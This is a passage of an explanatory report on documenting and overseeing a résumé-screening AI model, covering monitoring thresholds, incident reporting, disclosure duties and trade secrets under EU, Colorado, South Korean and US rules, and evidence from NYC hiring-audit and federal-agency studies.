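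| Indicator | Trigger | Action | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors the reviewer finds | 7 or more in a month, or none in two months | Check the model after a high count and the reviewer's work after a low one | Recruitment operations manager |
| Planted errors the reviewer catches | Fewer than 35 of the last 50 | Recalculate the residual risk; add a second reviewer | Recruitment operations manager |
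| Reviewer's median time per application | Under three minutes in any week | Reduce the daily load | Head of recruitment |
| Scores of 200 reference résumés | More than 10 change by over five points | Stop ranking; ask the supplier about updates | Vendor's head of data science |
| Résumés with missing dates after parsing | More than 2% in a week | Send them to a recruiter; repair the parser | Vendor's parser engineer |
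| Ratio of pass rates by ethnic group over 12 months | 95% interval entirely below 1 | Look for the cause; take legal advice | Employment counsel |

The first trigger is based on the number of errors the reviewer should find, which is about 32 a year, or 2.7 a month. If errors arrive at random at that rate, seven or more in one month would happen by chance about once in four years, so false alarms would be rare. The chance of finding none in two given months would be less than 1%. A low count can mean that there are fewer errors or that the reviewer has stopped reading carefully, and the planted errors help to distinguish the two.

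### Response, recovery and communication

A monitoring table covers only the first action after an alarm. The response, recovery and communication plans in item (D)(iv) of S. 3312 would cover the rest, for example if the parser starts to garble résumés on March 3 and nobody notices until March 24.

The response is to stop the ranking. The plan should name someone who can do this without calling a meeting and explain how recruiters will work in the meantime, perhaps by reading applications in random order.

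To recover from a fault, the employer has to find the people it wrongly rejected. If it receives 20,000 applications a year, it gets about 1,150 in three weeks, and rereading those takes 96 hours. The employer also needs logs that show which version of the system scored each person. If it keeps the logs only for the European minimum of six months and a fault goes unnoticed for a year, it may no longer be able to identify the first people affected. Keeping the logs longer would help, where data protection law allows it.

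The communication plan lists who informs the applicants, the vendor and the authorities. The vendor must also consider its other clients. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to believe that its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform deployers where applicable.

### Reporting serious incidents

Some failures also require a report to the authorities. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The last category matters most for hiring, where a model that has illegally disadvantaged disabled applicants for months probably qualifies and a single garbled résumé probably doesn't.

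Under Article 73, the provider reports as soon as it has established a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest dates run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- two days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious incidents

The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Engineers tend to want to fix the parser at once, so the plan should require them to save a copy of the faulty version first.

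A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The vendor in the example reports to the national authority, but it would generally report to the EU's AI Office if it had built the underlying language model itself.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft that companies can use to prepare. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft explains what counts as a serious incident and how the duty to report one fits with reporting under other EU laws.

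The starting date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* is August 2, 2026, but the rules that classify hiring systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2, 2027, so the vendor probably doesn't have to report incidents under it before then. The exemption for systems already on the market also appears to cover incident reports. If so, a vendor could sell an old, unchanged model in 2029 without having to report that it discriminates.

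### Oversight and user protection in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires operators of high-impact AI to have a plan to protect users and a mechanism for human intervention and supervision, as the law firm Cooley explains. Under the ministry's draft notice of September 2025, which Baker Botts summarises, operators define when and how people can intervene, set inspection schedules, train staff, and provide ways to interrupt the system and roll it back. They also publish the name and contact details of a responsible manager.

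Rollback goes further than the European requirement for a way to stop the system. If version 4.1 turns out to be worse than 4.0, the vendor needs a working copy of 4.0 and evidence that it is safe enough to use. In this example, 4.0 is not safe enough, at least without the reviewer, so the plan should name another fallback.

User protection begins during development, with lawful data collection, resistance to manipulation and tests of unusual cases. During operation, it includes real-time monitoring, attention to feedback, and remedies and compensation for harm. The "user" of the résumé model appears to be the employer, so a vendor that reads the word literally could write a plan that protects employers and ignores applicants. The law treats hiring systems as high-impact because of what they can do to applicants, so the plan should cover both groups.

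### Changes that reopen the assessment

A risk assessment describes one version of a system in one setting. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, and the technical file must describe relevant changes throughout the system's life. IPEX, the information exchange of the EU's parliaments, lists guidelines on substantial modification among those the Commission is preparing. Until they appear, the vendor has to judge cases like these:

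- Retraining on new applications. Even if the vendor planned this in the original assessment and needs no new one, it still has to repeat the tests, because new data can bring new errors.
- A new base model. This probably is a substantial modification unless the vendor planned for it. The description, risk map and tests all need redoing. So does the case for the reviewer, who reads only rejections with gaps, while the new model may make different mistakes.
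- A new use. If the employer starts to use the scores for promotions, nothing in the file about job applicants shows that the model can judge existing staff.
- New applicants or working habits. If the employer begins to recruit nurses, or recruiters stop reading earlier in the list, the software hasn't changed and the law may not require a new assessment. The error rate can still change, so the employer should reopen the risk map and test again.

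A fixed review date is a useful backstop only if the review covers more than the software. S. 3312 required updates every two years for critical-impact systems, but an update could state only that the system hadn't changed significantly and miss new applicants and habits.

### Common faults

Risk treatments often have no single owner, as in "HR and IT will monitor the model". A reader can test an entry by asking who would be held responsible if nobody had done the work.

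Alarms without thresholds are also common. If a plan requires action when errors are "unusually high", the person monitoring them has to decide what is unusual, probably in a busy month and with a manager who wants to keep hiring. Setting a threshold in advance avoids that argument. If the log shows no alarms from a trigger in two years, someone should check that the trigger still works.

The most serious fault is residual risk that nobody signed for. The file describes the reviewer and the 80% but omits the eight qualified applicants a year who are still wrongly rejected. Sometimes a committee has "noted" the risk, but no one has decided to accept it. An inspector can ask the chief operating officer how many qualified applicants the company expects to reject wrongly this year. An officer who answers "none" either never read the record or didn't understand it.

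## Giving the documentation to customers, regulators and the public

The vendor has the test report on version 4.0, and the employer has the record of the eight wrongful rejections it expects each year even after human review. Each company needs part of the other's file. Regulators may ask to see either file, and applicants are entitled to a small part. It helps to decide who will read each document before writing it, because a recruiter may not understand a warning that is clear to a data scientist.

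### From the vendor to the employer

S. 3312, the EU AI Act and Colorado's SB 26-189 all require developers to inform deployers, but they differ on the subjects.

| Subject | S. 3312, section 203(a)(3) | EU AI Act, Article 13 | Colorado, SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Purpose; permitted, restricted and prohibited uses and users | Intended purpose; risks from foreseeable misuse | Intended uses; known harmful or inappropriate uses |
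| Training data | Size, sources, types, copyrighted material, personal information | Relevant information, when appropriate | Categories, as far as the developer knows them |
| Structure | Inputs, outputs, model size, architecture | Hardware needs, expected lifetime, maintenance | Not listed |
| Test results | Not listed | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; results for particular groups, when appropriate | Not listed |
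| Limits and risks | Known or reasonably foreseeable during development | Known or foreseeable | Known |
| Explaining an output | Not listed | Information that helps the deployer interpret it, where applicable | What the deployer needs to explain an adverse decision |
| Oversight | Recommended safeguards | Oversight measures; how to collect and read the logs | Instructions for monitoring and human review |
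| Later changes | Not listed | Changes planned in the first conformity assessment | Notice within a reasonable time |

The U.S. Senate committee seems to have written its list with large general-purpose models in mind. An employer can do little with a model's size and architecture, or with an account of the copyrighted works in its training data. The error rate would be much more useful, but the list omits it. The employer could still argue that it reasonably needed test results for its own report. The item on limits and risks covers only those apparent "at the time of the development". If the vendor discovered after the sale that its parser garbles two-column résumés, nothing on the list would expressly require it to tell its customers.

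The European instructions for use are the most informative of the three documents. The vendor of the résumé model would have to state that version 4.0 wrongly rejected 1 applicant in 500, explain how it measured that rate, and warn that employment gaps and unusual layouts make errors more likely. The vendor must give results for particular groups only "when appropriate", but it would have trouble arguing that leaving them out is appropriate for a hiring model.

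The Colorado General Assembly wrote a shorter list with a better rule on changes. The vendor must tell customers about any update that it knows, or should know, is likely to affect the model's output in a way that matters for its intended use. Public release notes are enough if the vendor also alerts each customer directly. The repealed 2024 act required more, including summaries of the training data, known discrimination risks and a public inventory of uses, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Developers would also have had to report a discrimination risk to deployers and the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it.

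Colorado's attorney general can add detail through rules. Under the August draft from the Colorado Department of Law, the vendor would name the types of decision its model is and isn't meant for. The vendor would also explain how to monitor the model with aggregate data and how to find the main factors behind a particular score. Vendors should check these points in the adopted rules.

The August draft also gave employers a strong reason to question vendors before buying. An employer that couldn't explain the principal reasons for an adverse result would break the disclosure rule. Fisher Phillips concludes that if a vendor can't supply those reasons, employers can't use its tool for decisions in Colorado.

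### From suppliers to the vendor

The vendor depends on its own supplier in the same way. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The rule exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose AI models. A vendor that accepts a model supplier's standard terms without reading them may not get any of these commitments.

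Article 53, which already applies, also requires companies that make general-purpose models to give anyone who builds on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits and to comply with the act. The information must include the tasks the model is for, its acceptable uses, and the type and origin of its training data.

In the example, the supplier described its data as public web pages and licensed text but declined to say whether the data included résumés. It could argue that this description gives the data's type and origin. The vendor could reply that it can't assess a hiring model without knowing whether résumés were included. If the supplier signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, it also promised to answer requests for information the vendor needs, normally within 14 days.

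The vendor can also check the summary of training data that makers of general-purpose models must publish. In the European Commission's template for the summary, makers list the internet domains from which they collected the most content. If large job sites are on the list, the model was probably trained on résumés or job advertisements. That gives the vendor a reason to test whether the model learned to mark down employment gaps, though it doesn't show that it did.

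### From companies to regulators

S. 3312 is the only one of these measures that requires regular filing. If an employer didn't file its report, the Secretary of Commerce had to notify it and order it to submit the report at once. The Secretary could impose a penalty only if the report was still missing 15 days later. An employer could therefore have used the model for a year without a report and, once notified, avoided a fine by submitting one within 15 days.

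The bill set the penalty for each violation at the greater of an amount up to $300,000 and twice the value of the AI product. It didn't specify whether "value" meant the licence fee, the price of the whole system or something else. For an intentional violation, the Secretary could also have banned the employer from using such a system.

For high-impact systems, only deployers would have faced these penalties. A vendor that refused to provide information would have broken the bill's rules, but the Secretary could have fined it only if it was also a deployer. The employer would have had to explain the gaps in its report and rely on its contract with the vendor to get the information.

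European providers must finish the technical file before sale and use it in the conformity assessment, which most providers of hiring systems carry out themselves. For products such as medical devices, an outside body reads the file. Providers don't routinely send the file to a regulator, but a national authority can demand the documentation with a reasoned request, and the provider must supply it in a language the authority can easily understand. Colorado and South Korea also rely on records that companies keep and hand over if an official asks.

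| Law and company | Who receives what | When | How long to keep it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3312, deployer (never enacted) | Secretary of Commerce: report | Before use, yearly, after a material change | No period set | $300,000 or twice the product's value, whichever is greater |
| EU, provider of a high-risk system | Deployer: instructions. Authority: file. Public: database entry | File, instructions and entry before sale; file shown on request | File: 10 years after the system goes on the market. Logs: at least 6 months | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
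| EU, deployer | People affected: notice that it uses the system. Authority: logs | Notice from the start of use; logs on request | Logs: at least 6 months | Same |
| Colorado, developer | Deployer: documentation and notices of updates | From January 1, 2027; updates within a reasonable time | 3 years after creating the record | $20,000 per violation |
| Colorado, deployer | People affected: notice and explanation | Before use; within 30 days of an adverse decision | 3 years after the decision | Same |
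| South Korea, operator of high-impact AI | Public: main points of its measures. Ministry: documents | On its website while it offers the system; in an investigation | 5 years | 30 million won (about $20,000), for disobeying an order to comply |

In Europe, a company that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request faces a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. This could apply to a vendor that submits a test log with the failed runs left out.

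According to *Colorado’s AI Act was repealed and replaced by SB 26-189* (Braidwood, 2026), Colorado's penalty figure comes from its general consumer protection law. The figure is smaller than the European one, but the law counts each consumer separately, so an employer that failed to send 1,000 explanations could in theory owe $20 million. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and until 2030 a company normally has 60 days to correct a violation first, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. In October the attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected that such a statement doesn't bind the office later.

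Colorado's act applies to all covered decisions made after it takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It therefore has no equivalent of the European exemption for models already on the market.

### Keeping the records long enough

The two retention periods in Colorado start on different dates. Suppose the vendor writes its statement of known limitations on January 4, 2027, and the employer rejects an applicant using the same model on December 3, 2029. The vendor may delete the statement in January 2030, but the employer must be able to show until December 2032 that it complied. The employer should therefore save its own dated copy of every document and update notice rather than rely on a link to the vendor's customer portal.

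A vendor that sells in all these places could keep all its documentation for ten years, except for personal data. European law requires the vendor to keep the test report and the rest of the technical file for that long. This doesn't automatically allow it to keep the 3,000 applications behind the report, because data protection law limits how long a company can store personal data it no longer needs. The vendor can keep the counts, the method and an anonymised description of each error. Before the test begins, it should decide when to delete the applications, because a reviewer may want to re-judge some of them.

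Colorado requires developers to keep version identifiers and changelogs, which make it easier to match a logged score to the right test report.

### What applicants and the public can see

S. 3312 called its filing a "transparency report", but section 203 didn't require anyone to publish it or give rejected applicants any information. A journalist could have requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

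South Korea requires companies to publish the main points of their risk-management plan and of their arrangements for explaining results and protecting users. Companies publish these on a website or somewhere similar and may leave out trade secrets. The contact details of the responsible manager are useful to applicants. But the term "main points" is vague, and a vendor could publish a few paragraphs general enough to fit any product.

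The EU is setting up a public database in which providers must register most listed high-risk systems before sale. The entry for the résumé model would include the vendor's name, the intended purpose, a short description of the data it uses and how it works, the countries where it is available, and the declaration of conformity. It would also include the instructions for use, so anyone, including competitors and reporters, could read the error rate and the warning about employment gaps. The vendor's lawyers may therefore want to soften the warnings that recruiters most need. The employer should compare the published instructions with what the vendor's engineers tell it.

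Unlike a public authority, a private employer doesn't have to register its use of the model. It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, but the law doesn't expressly require it to name the product, and the database is hard to search without the name.

After an adverse decision in Colorado, the employer must describe the model's role in plain language and explain how to request more information, including the model's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. A rejected applicant could use the name to look up the product in the European database, if the vendor also sells it there.

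There was disagreement over how much detail Colorado applicants should receive. The August draft would have required employers to disclose the score itself if it was a principal reason for the rejection, and to name every source of personal data. Crenshaw wanted broader categories, such as "public records", because an employer with many suppliers may be unable to trace each item. That is a fair point about data that has passed through several brokers, but a weaker one for an employer whose model reads only the résumé the applicant uploaded.

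### Simplified documentation for smaller firms

A firm with twelve engineers can't afford to write the same file as a multinational company, so the AI Act provides a simplified form for Annex IV. The form was originally only for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), but the July 2026 amendment extended it to small mid-caps.

| Category | Staff | Financial limit |
|---|---|---|
| SME | Fewer than 250 | Turnover up to €50 million or balance sheet up to €43 million |
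| Small mid-cap | Fewer than 750 | Turnover up to €150 million or balance sheet up to €129 million |

According to the recitals, small mid-caps face administrative burdens similar to those of SMEs, and a growing firm shouldn't suddenly have to meet the rules for large companies. The old threshold gave a vendor with 249 employees an incentive to postpone hiring one more so that it could keep using the shorter form.

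The form simplifies only the vendor's description of its work. A small vendor still has to map its risks, test against limits it set beforehand and reduce the risks it finds. It needs the same 2,995 test cases as a large vendor. The instructions for use have no short version, so the employer is entitled to the same information from a vendor of any size.

The number of people a model can harm doesn't depend on how many people its maker employs. A vendor with 30 staff might score applicants for hundreds of employers. It can reasonably shorten the history of its design decisions, but it would be unwise to shorten the test report, which its customers will ask for anyway.

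Maximum fines are also lower for SMEs, which face the smaller of the two amounts. A vendor with a turnover of €20 million would risk up to €600,000 for most violations instead of €15 million.

The American measures have no simplified documentation form for small organisations. Section 203 of S. 3312 made no allowance for size. Zweifel-Keegan points out that Colorado's act applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. California's rules exclude many smaller businesses. A short form is less necessary in Colorado because the act requires so little documentation, but a small employer with one recruiter may still find the notices and explanations a burden.

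### Trade secrets

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. A competitor with the scoring model's weights could copy years of work, and an applicant who knew exactly how the vendor detects hidden text could get around the check. But a vendor can also use secrecy to hide a bad result, and outsiders have trouble telling the difference without seeing the information.

S. 3312 resolved the conflict in the companies' favour by letting deployers withhold trade secrets, other intellectual property and "confidential business information". The last category is by far the broadest. A trade secret must have value because competitors don't know it, but a company can call almost any internal document confidential. The employer could have called the finding that its model wrongly rejects 1 applicant in 500 confidential.

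The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the risks of AI, wanted the exemption to cover only information that isn't necessary for judging compliance. Under that rule the employer could have withheld the model's source code but not its error rate. Companies might object that the Secretary could then demand nearly anything by calling it necessary, so the term would need a definition. They might also object that government files can leak, but this concern is weaker because federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation.

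The exemption also mentioned only deployers, so the vendor had no express right to withhold secrets from the employer, but the employer could withhold them from the Secretary. The employer, which had a commercial interest in the model, might therefore have known more about its faults than the official responsible for enforcing the law.

European law treats regulators differently from customers and the public. Regulators can see the full documentation and the data used to train and test the model. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. They must keep what they learn confidential. Giving regulators this access is more sensible than the American exemption, because they don't compete with the vendor. Suppliers and vendors may protect trade secrets when they exchange information with each other.

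The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in February 2025, after an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. The ruling concerned decisions made entirely by automated means under data protection law, so it could well apply to job applicants ranked so low that no recruiter sees them.

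Colorado's August draft offered the most practical rule. It would let a developer withhold a trade secret from a deployer if the developer cited its legal authority to do so and provided enough other information to satisfy the act. The act already requires the developer to tell the deployer that it has withheld something.

Crenshaw raised a different worry about the October draft, which treated a person's final score as personal data that the employer must hand over on request. The worry was that competitors or fraudsters might use scores to reconstruct the model. They would need many scores to do that, because one applicant's score reveals very little. A determined competitor could already learn more by submitting hundreds of invented résumés and seeing which ones led to interviews.

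### What the vendor gives the employer

For the résumé model, the vendor might divide the information like this (all details are illustrative).

| Subject | The vendor gives | The vendor may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Ranking applicants for office jobs; not for promotions or dismissals | Nothing |
| Test results | 6 wrongful rejections in 3,000, the 95% interval, pass rates by group, the method | Results that would identify another client |
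| Training data | Types of application, countries, years, who labelled them, any sensitive data | Clients' names; the applications themselves |
| Known faults | Employment gaps, two-column résumés, hidden text | The exact method of detecting hidden text |
| Scoring | Main factors in general, and those that lowered a particular applicant's score | Source code and model weights |
| Supplier's model | Name, version, and what the supplier said about its data | Price; technical details under a confidentiality agreement |
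| Changes | Notice of version 4.1 and its test report before it goes live | Plans for later products |

The other clients' applications are confidential mainly because they contain personal data, so the vendor shouldn't describe them as a trade secret. The distinction matters because removing names and other identifying details may solve a privacy problem, while protecting a trade secret may require a confidentiality agreement or an inspection at the vendor's office.

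A refusal should be as specific as the rest of the file. The vendor's notice might read:

> We have withheld the model's weights and our method of detecting hidden text, which we treat as trade secrets under Colorado law. Instead, we list the ten factors that most affect scores. For any applicant you ask about, we will tell you which of these factors lowered their score. In our last test, the detection method found 46 of 50 hidden texts. An auditor bound by confidentiality may inspect the weights and the method at our office.

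The employer can still explain a rejection and estimate how often applicants cheat successfully, so it loses little. If the vendor wrote only that "model details are proprietary", the employer couldn't tell applicants why they were rejected or find out whether the vendor had fixed the problem with employment gaps.

The employer should ask for this notice before it signs the contract, so that the contract can list the documents the vendor must deliver with each version and let the employer stop paying if they don't arrive. Once recruiters depend on the ranking, replacing the model takes months, and the vendor has less reason to answer questions.

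## How the documentation is checked and whether it works

An internal auditor, a customer, an outside assessor or a government official may judge a risk-management file. They usually don't have time to repeat the vendor's tests or watch recruiters for a month. But they can learn a lot by following one risk through the file, because different people write the documents at different times and tend to leave gaps between them.

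### Following one risk through the file

One risk in the risk register is that the résumé model rejects qualified applicants whose employment gap came from illness. The reviewer starts at that row and looks for the limit that applies to the risk, the test that measured it, the safeguard that reduces it, and the alarm that would go off if the safeguard stopped working. The model version, the group of people and the numbers should match across documents. The illustrative file for the résumé model looks careful, but in several places the reviewer cannot trace the risk from one document to the next.

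| Document | What it contains | Where the trail breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk register | High severity; likelihood "unknown until tested" | Nobody entered the result after the test report of November 9 |
| Risk tolerance | At most 1 wrongful rejection in 1,000, "with separate limits for exposed groups" | No number for applicants who have been ill |
| Test report | 6 wrongful rejections in 3,000; pass rates by ethnic group | No error rate for applicants who have been ill |
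| Treatment record | A human reviewer rereads rejections with a gap; acceptance of the risk expires March 31, 2027 | Version 4.1 is due the same day, which leaves no time to test it |
| Monitoring plan | Alarm if the human reviewer catches fewer than 35 of 50 planted errors | A catch rate just above the alarm could still break the limit |

The missing error rate is the most serious problem. About 60 of the 3,000 applicants in the test would have had a gap caused by illness. Even if the model had made no errors among them, the test would rule out only error rates above roughly 1 in 20. Updating the register takes a minute, but reanalysing the old data can't fix this problem, so the vendor has to run a separate test or stop giving the model employment dates.

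The fault in the monitoring plan is harder to spot. Catching 35 of 50 planted errors is a rate of 70%, so if the model makes 40 errors a year, 12 get through, which is within the limit of 20. But the test was consistent with up to 87 errors a year, of which 26 would get through without setting off the alarm. Whoever chose 35 probably considered only the best estimate.

A reviewer should also work backwards from something outside the file, such as a complaint from an applicant with a two-column résumé. The logs should show which version of the system scored that person, and the reviewer should be able to trace that version to a test report and an entry in the risk register. This can reveal risks the company never wrote down, which a reviewer could miss by working forwards to check whether the company dealt with the risks it recorded.

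Checking the dates separately can show whether the risk was accepted before the system was used. If the model began ranking applicants in November and the chief operating officer accepted the risk on December 1, the officer was approving a system already in use.

A reviewer who follows only a few risks can miss problems with the others. Suppose a register has 30 risks and the trail is broken for three of them. A reviewer who picks five risks at random will miss all three 57% of the time, and one who picks ten will miss them 28% of the time. It makes sense to choose the most severe risks first and then add a few at random, so the company can't predict which ones to tidy up.

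A consistent file can still be false, so the reviewer should check some facts directly, for instance by having the vendor rescore twenty résumés during the visit or by asking the person listed as a risk's owner what they did about that risk last month.

### Self-assessment, outside assessors and regulators

Companies do most of the checking themselves. They know their systems best and have full access to them, but they lose money if the assessment is unfavorable. Self-assessment works best when the company expects an outsider to review the result.

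An outside assessor is more independent in principle, but the company usually chooses and pays the assessor, who may see only what the company provides. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York City's rules on hiring audits largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer that leases its model can't give an auditor the vendor's code or training data, because it has no access to them itself.

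Who pays the assessor can matter a great deal. In an experiment published in 2013 on 473 polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors reported far more truthfully than auditors the factories had picked and paid, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Smoke is easier to measure than hiring errors, so the result may not fully carry over to AI audits. It is still some of the best evidence that the design of an audit can change what a company does as well as what it reports.

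Regulators can demand documents that a customer can't, but they often receive them late and may lack the power to act on them. The U.S. Senate committee's version of S. 3312 required companies to assess critical-impact systems, such as biometric identification, at least 30 days before launch and to report to the Secretary of Commerce within 90 days of finishing the assessment. A company that finished on the last permitted day could have filed its report 60 days after launch. Under section 206(a)(4), the Secretary could not keep a system from the public on the basis of the report.

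An official who read that a system had failed its own tests could not have stopped the launch for that reason, though the Secretary could still have investigated and imposed penalties. There is a case for this rule, since approving every system in advance would take many expert officials and could delay useful products. Companies would have certified their own compliance with the government's testing standards, and once a standard covered a subject, they would no longer have had to answer the Secretary's requests for information on it. This exemption seems backwards, because a standard gives officials something definite to check the information against.

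### New York City's hiring law

New York City has required employers to document hiring models for longer than any other jurisdiction. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, or how often it scores them above the median. The law sets no minimum result, so an employer can publish poor results and keep using the tool, although discrimination law still applies.

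For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 students to look for these documents in October and November 2023. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city.

The study can't show whether the roughly 95% of employers for which it found no document broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Employers judge this for themselves and don't have to tell anyone what they decided. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Others may have sent notices only to job applicants, so the students, who didn't apply, wouldn't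 have seen them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no document and can't tell whether the employer owed one.

The study would have been much more informative if the law had required employers to publish a short note explaining why their tool wasn't covered. The students could then have counted the employers that had neither an audit nor a note. European providers that claim an exemption already have to write such a note.

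The audits that employers did publish have serious weaknesses. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every one they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 62% of the audits, they couldn't identify the job the employer used the tool for, and in 86% they couldn't identify the date of first use, which the law requires. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

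Auditors may use test data if an employer has too few past applications, and at least one audit relied on scores from a random-number generator. Employers may also pool their data with other customers of the same vendor, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. An audit based on pooled data should at least state how many cases came from the employer that posted it.

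Missing answers caused the most trouble. In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnic group of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected *s* of *n* people known to belong to a group, and another *x* applicants gave no answer, the group's true selection rate lies between:

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

In the résumé model's test, 50 of 200 people in group B (25%) passed, compared with 30% of group A, a ratio of 0.83. Suppose 100 applicants who skipped the question also belonged to group B. If none of them passed, the ratio would fall to 0.56, and if all of them did, it would rise to 1.67. This uncertainty adds to the statistical margin of error, and a larger sample would not reduce it if the same share of people skipped the question.

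When Gerchick and colleagues assigned all the missing people to one group at a time, 70% of the ratios could have been below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If the missing people resembled the others, 28% of the ratios were below the threshold.

The two studies report different results on how often the tools fell short, partly because they counted different things. Wright and colleagues counted ratios and found only nine of 386 below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. A single audit report can contain dozens of ratios, and the second study also covered more audits. Neither figure describes hiring tools in general, because employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit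 and then declined to post it.

Enforcement was weak as well. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

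The difference between one problem and 17 shows how much the findings depend on the reviewer. According to DLA Piper, the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department also has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The first two years therefore show how the law worked with little enforcement, and the next two may differ.

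### Federal agencies and their own AI

The US government has placed a stricter duty on itself than on private companies. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on how federal agencies may use AI. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even with human oversight. A federal agency that ranked job applicants with the résumé model might be covered even if a recruiter read every application.

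Agencies had 365 days to document a set of minimum practices for these uses. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm, staff training, fail-safes, a way to appeal and a way for users to give feedback. An agency that doesn't follow them must safely stop using the AI, which is a firmer rule than any in S. 3312. Small, short pilots are exempt under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver, or state that it has none.

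The memorandum is executive policy, so a president can change it without Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the duty to keep an inventory of AI uses has a firmer basis because it comes from a statute. The practices have nevertheless survived one change of administration. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the Biden and Trump versions to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

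The AI risk-management deadline for federal agencies was April 3, 2026. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and compared their answers with the agencies' published inventories.

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the risk-management fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
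| Labor | Listed one high-impact use; said it had paused or ended any that fell short |
| NASA | Listed one high-impact use, without a completed independent review |
| State | Listed two high-impact uses, neither with information on appeals; retired a third |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; another did not yet meet all the requirements |
| Energy | Reclassified two uses as not high-impact; reported one waiver, for a document search tool |
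| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had not published an updated inventory |

The inventories made some problems visible. NASA's spokesperson said its high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but the public inventory showed that the independent review wasn't finished. Reporters couldn't have checked the spokesperson's answer against a general promise to use AI responsibly.

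They also show how an agency can avoid the requirements by changing a label. Some of these changes may be justified. The Energy Department's two uses were Microsoft Copilot products, and an office assistant often isn't the main basis for a decision about anyone. But outsiders can't judge whether a change is justified without knowing the reasons for it. The memorandum requires agencies to give written reasons when they exclude a use in a category presumed to be high-impact, and to publish a summary.

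The official who grants waivers and oversees compliance must also promote the agency's use of AI. This is like letting the head of recruitment alone decide whether the résumé model is good enough. OMB requires a process for independent review before an agency accepts a risk, which should help, but NASA hadn't completed that step and the Energy Department waived it.

Inventories are also limited to what agencies choose to report. In August 2026, a state audit drew attention to New York City's reliance on its agencies to report their own AI tools (City & State, 2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That increase may reflect better reporting or just greater use of AI.

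### Europe, South Korea and the frontier companies

There is no comparable evidence yet on the EU's technical files, because the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027. Researchers can grade templates or files that volunteers have written, but companies may behave differently when they risk a fine.

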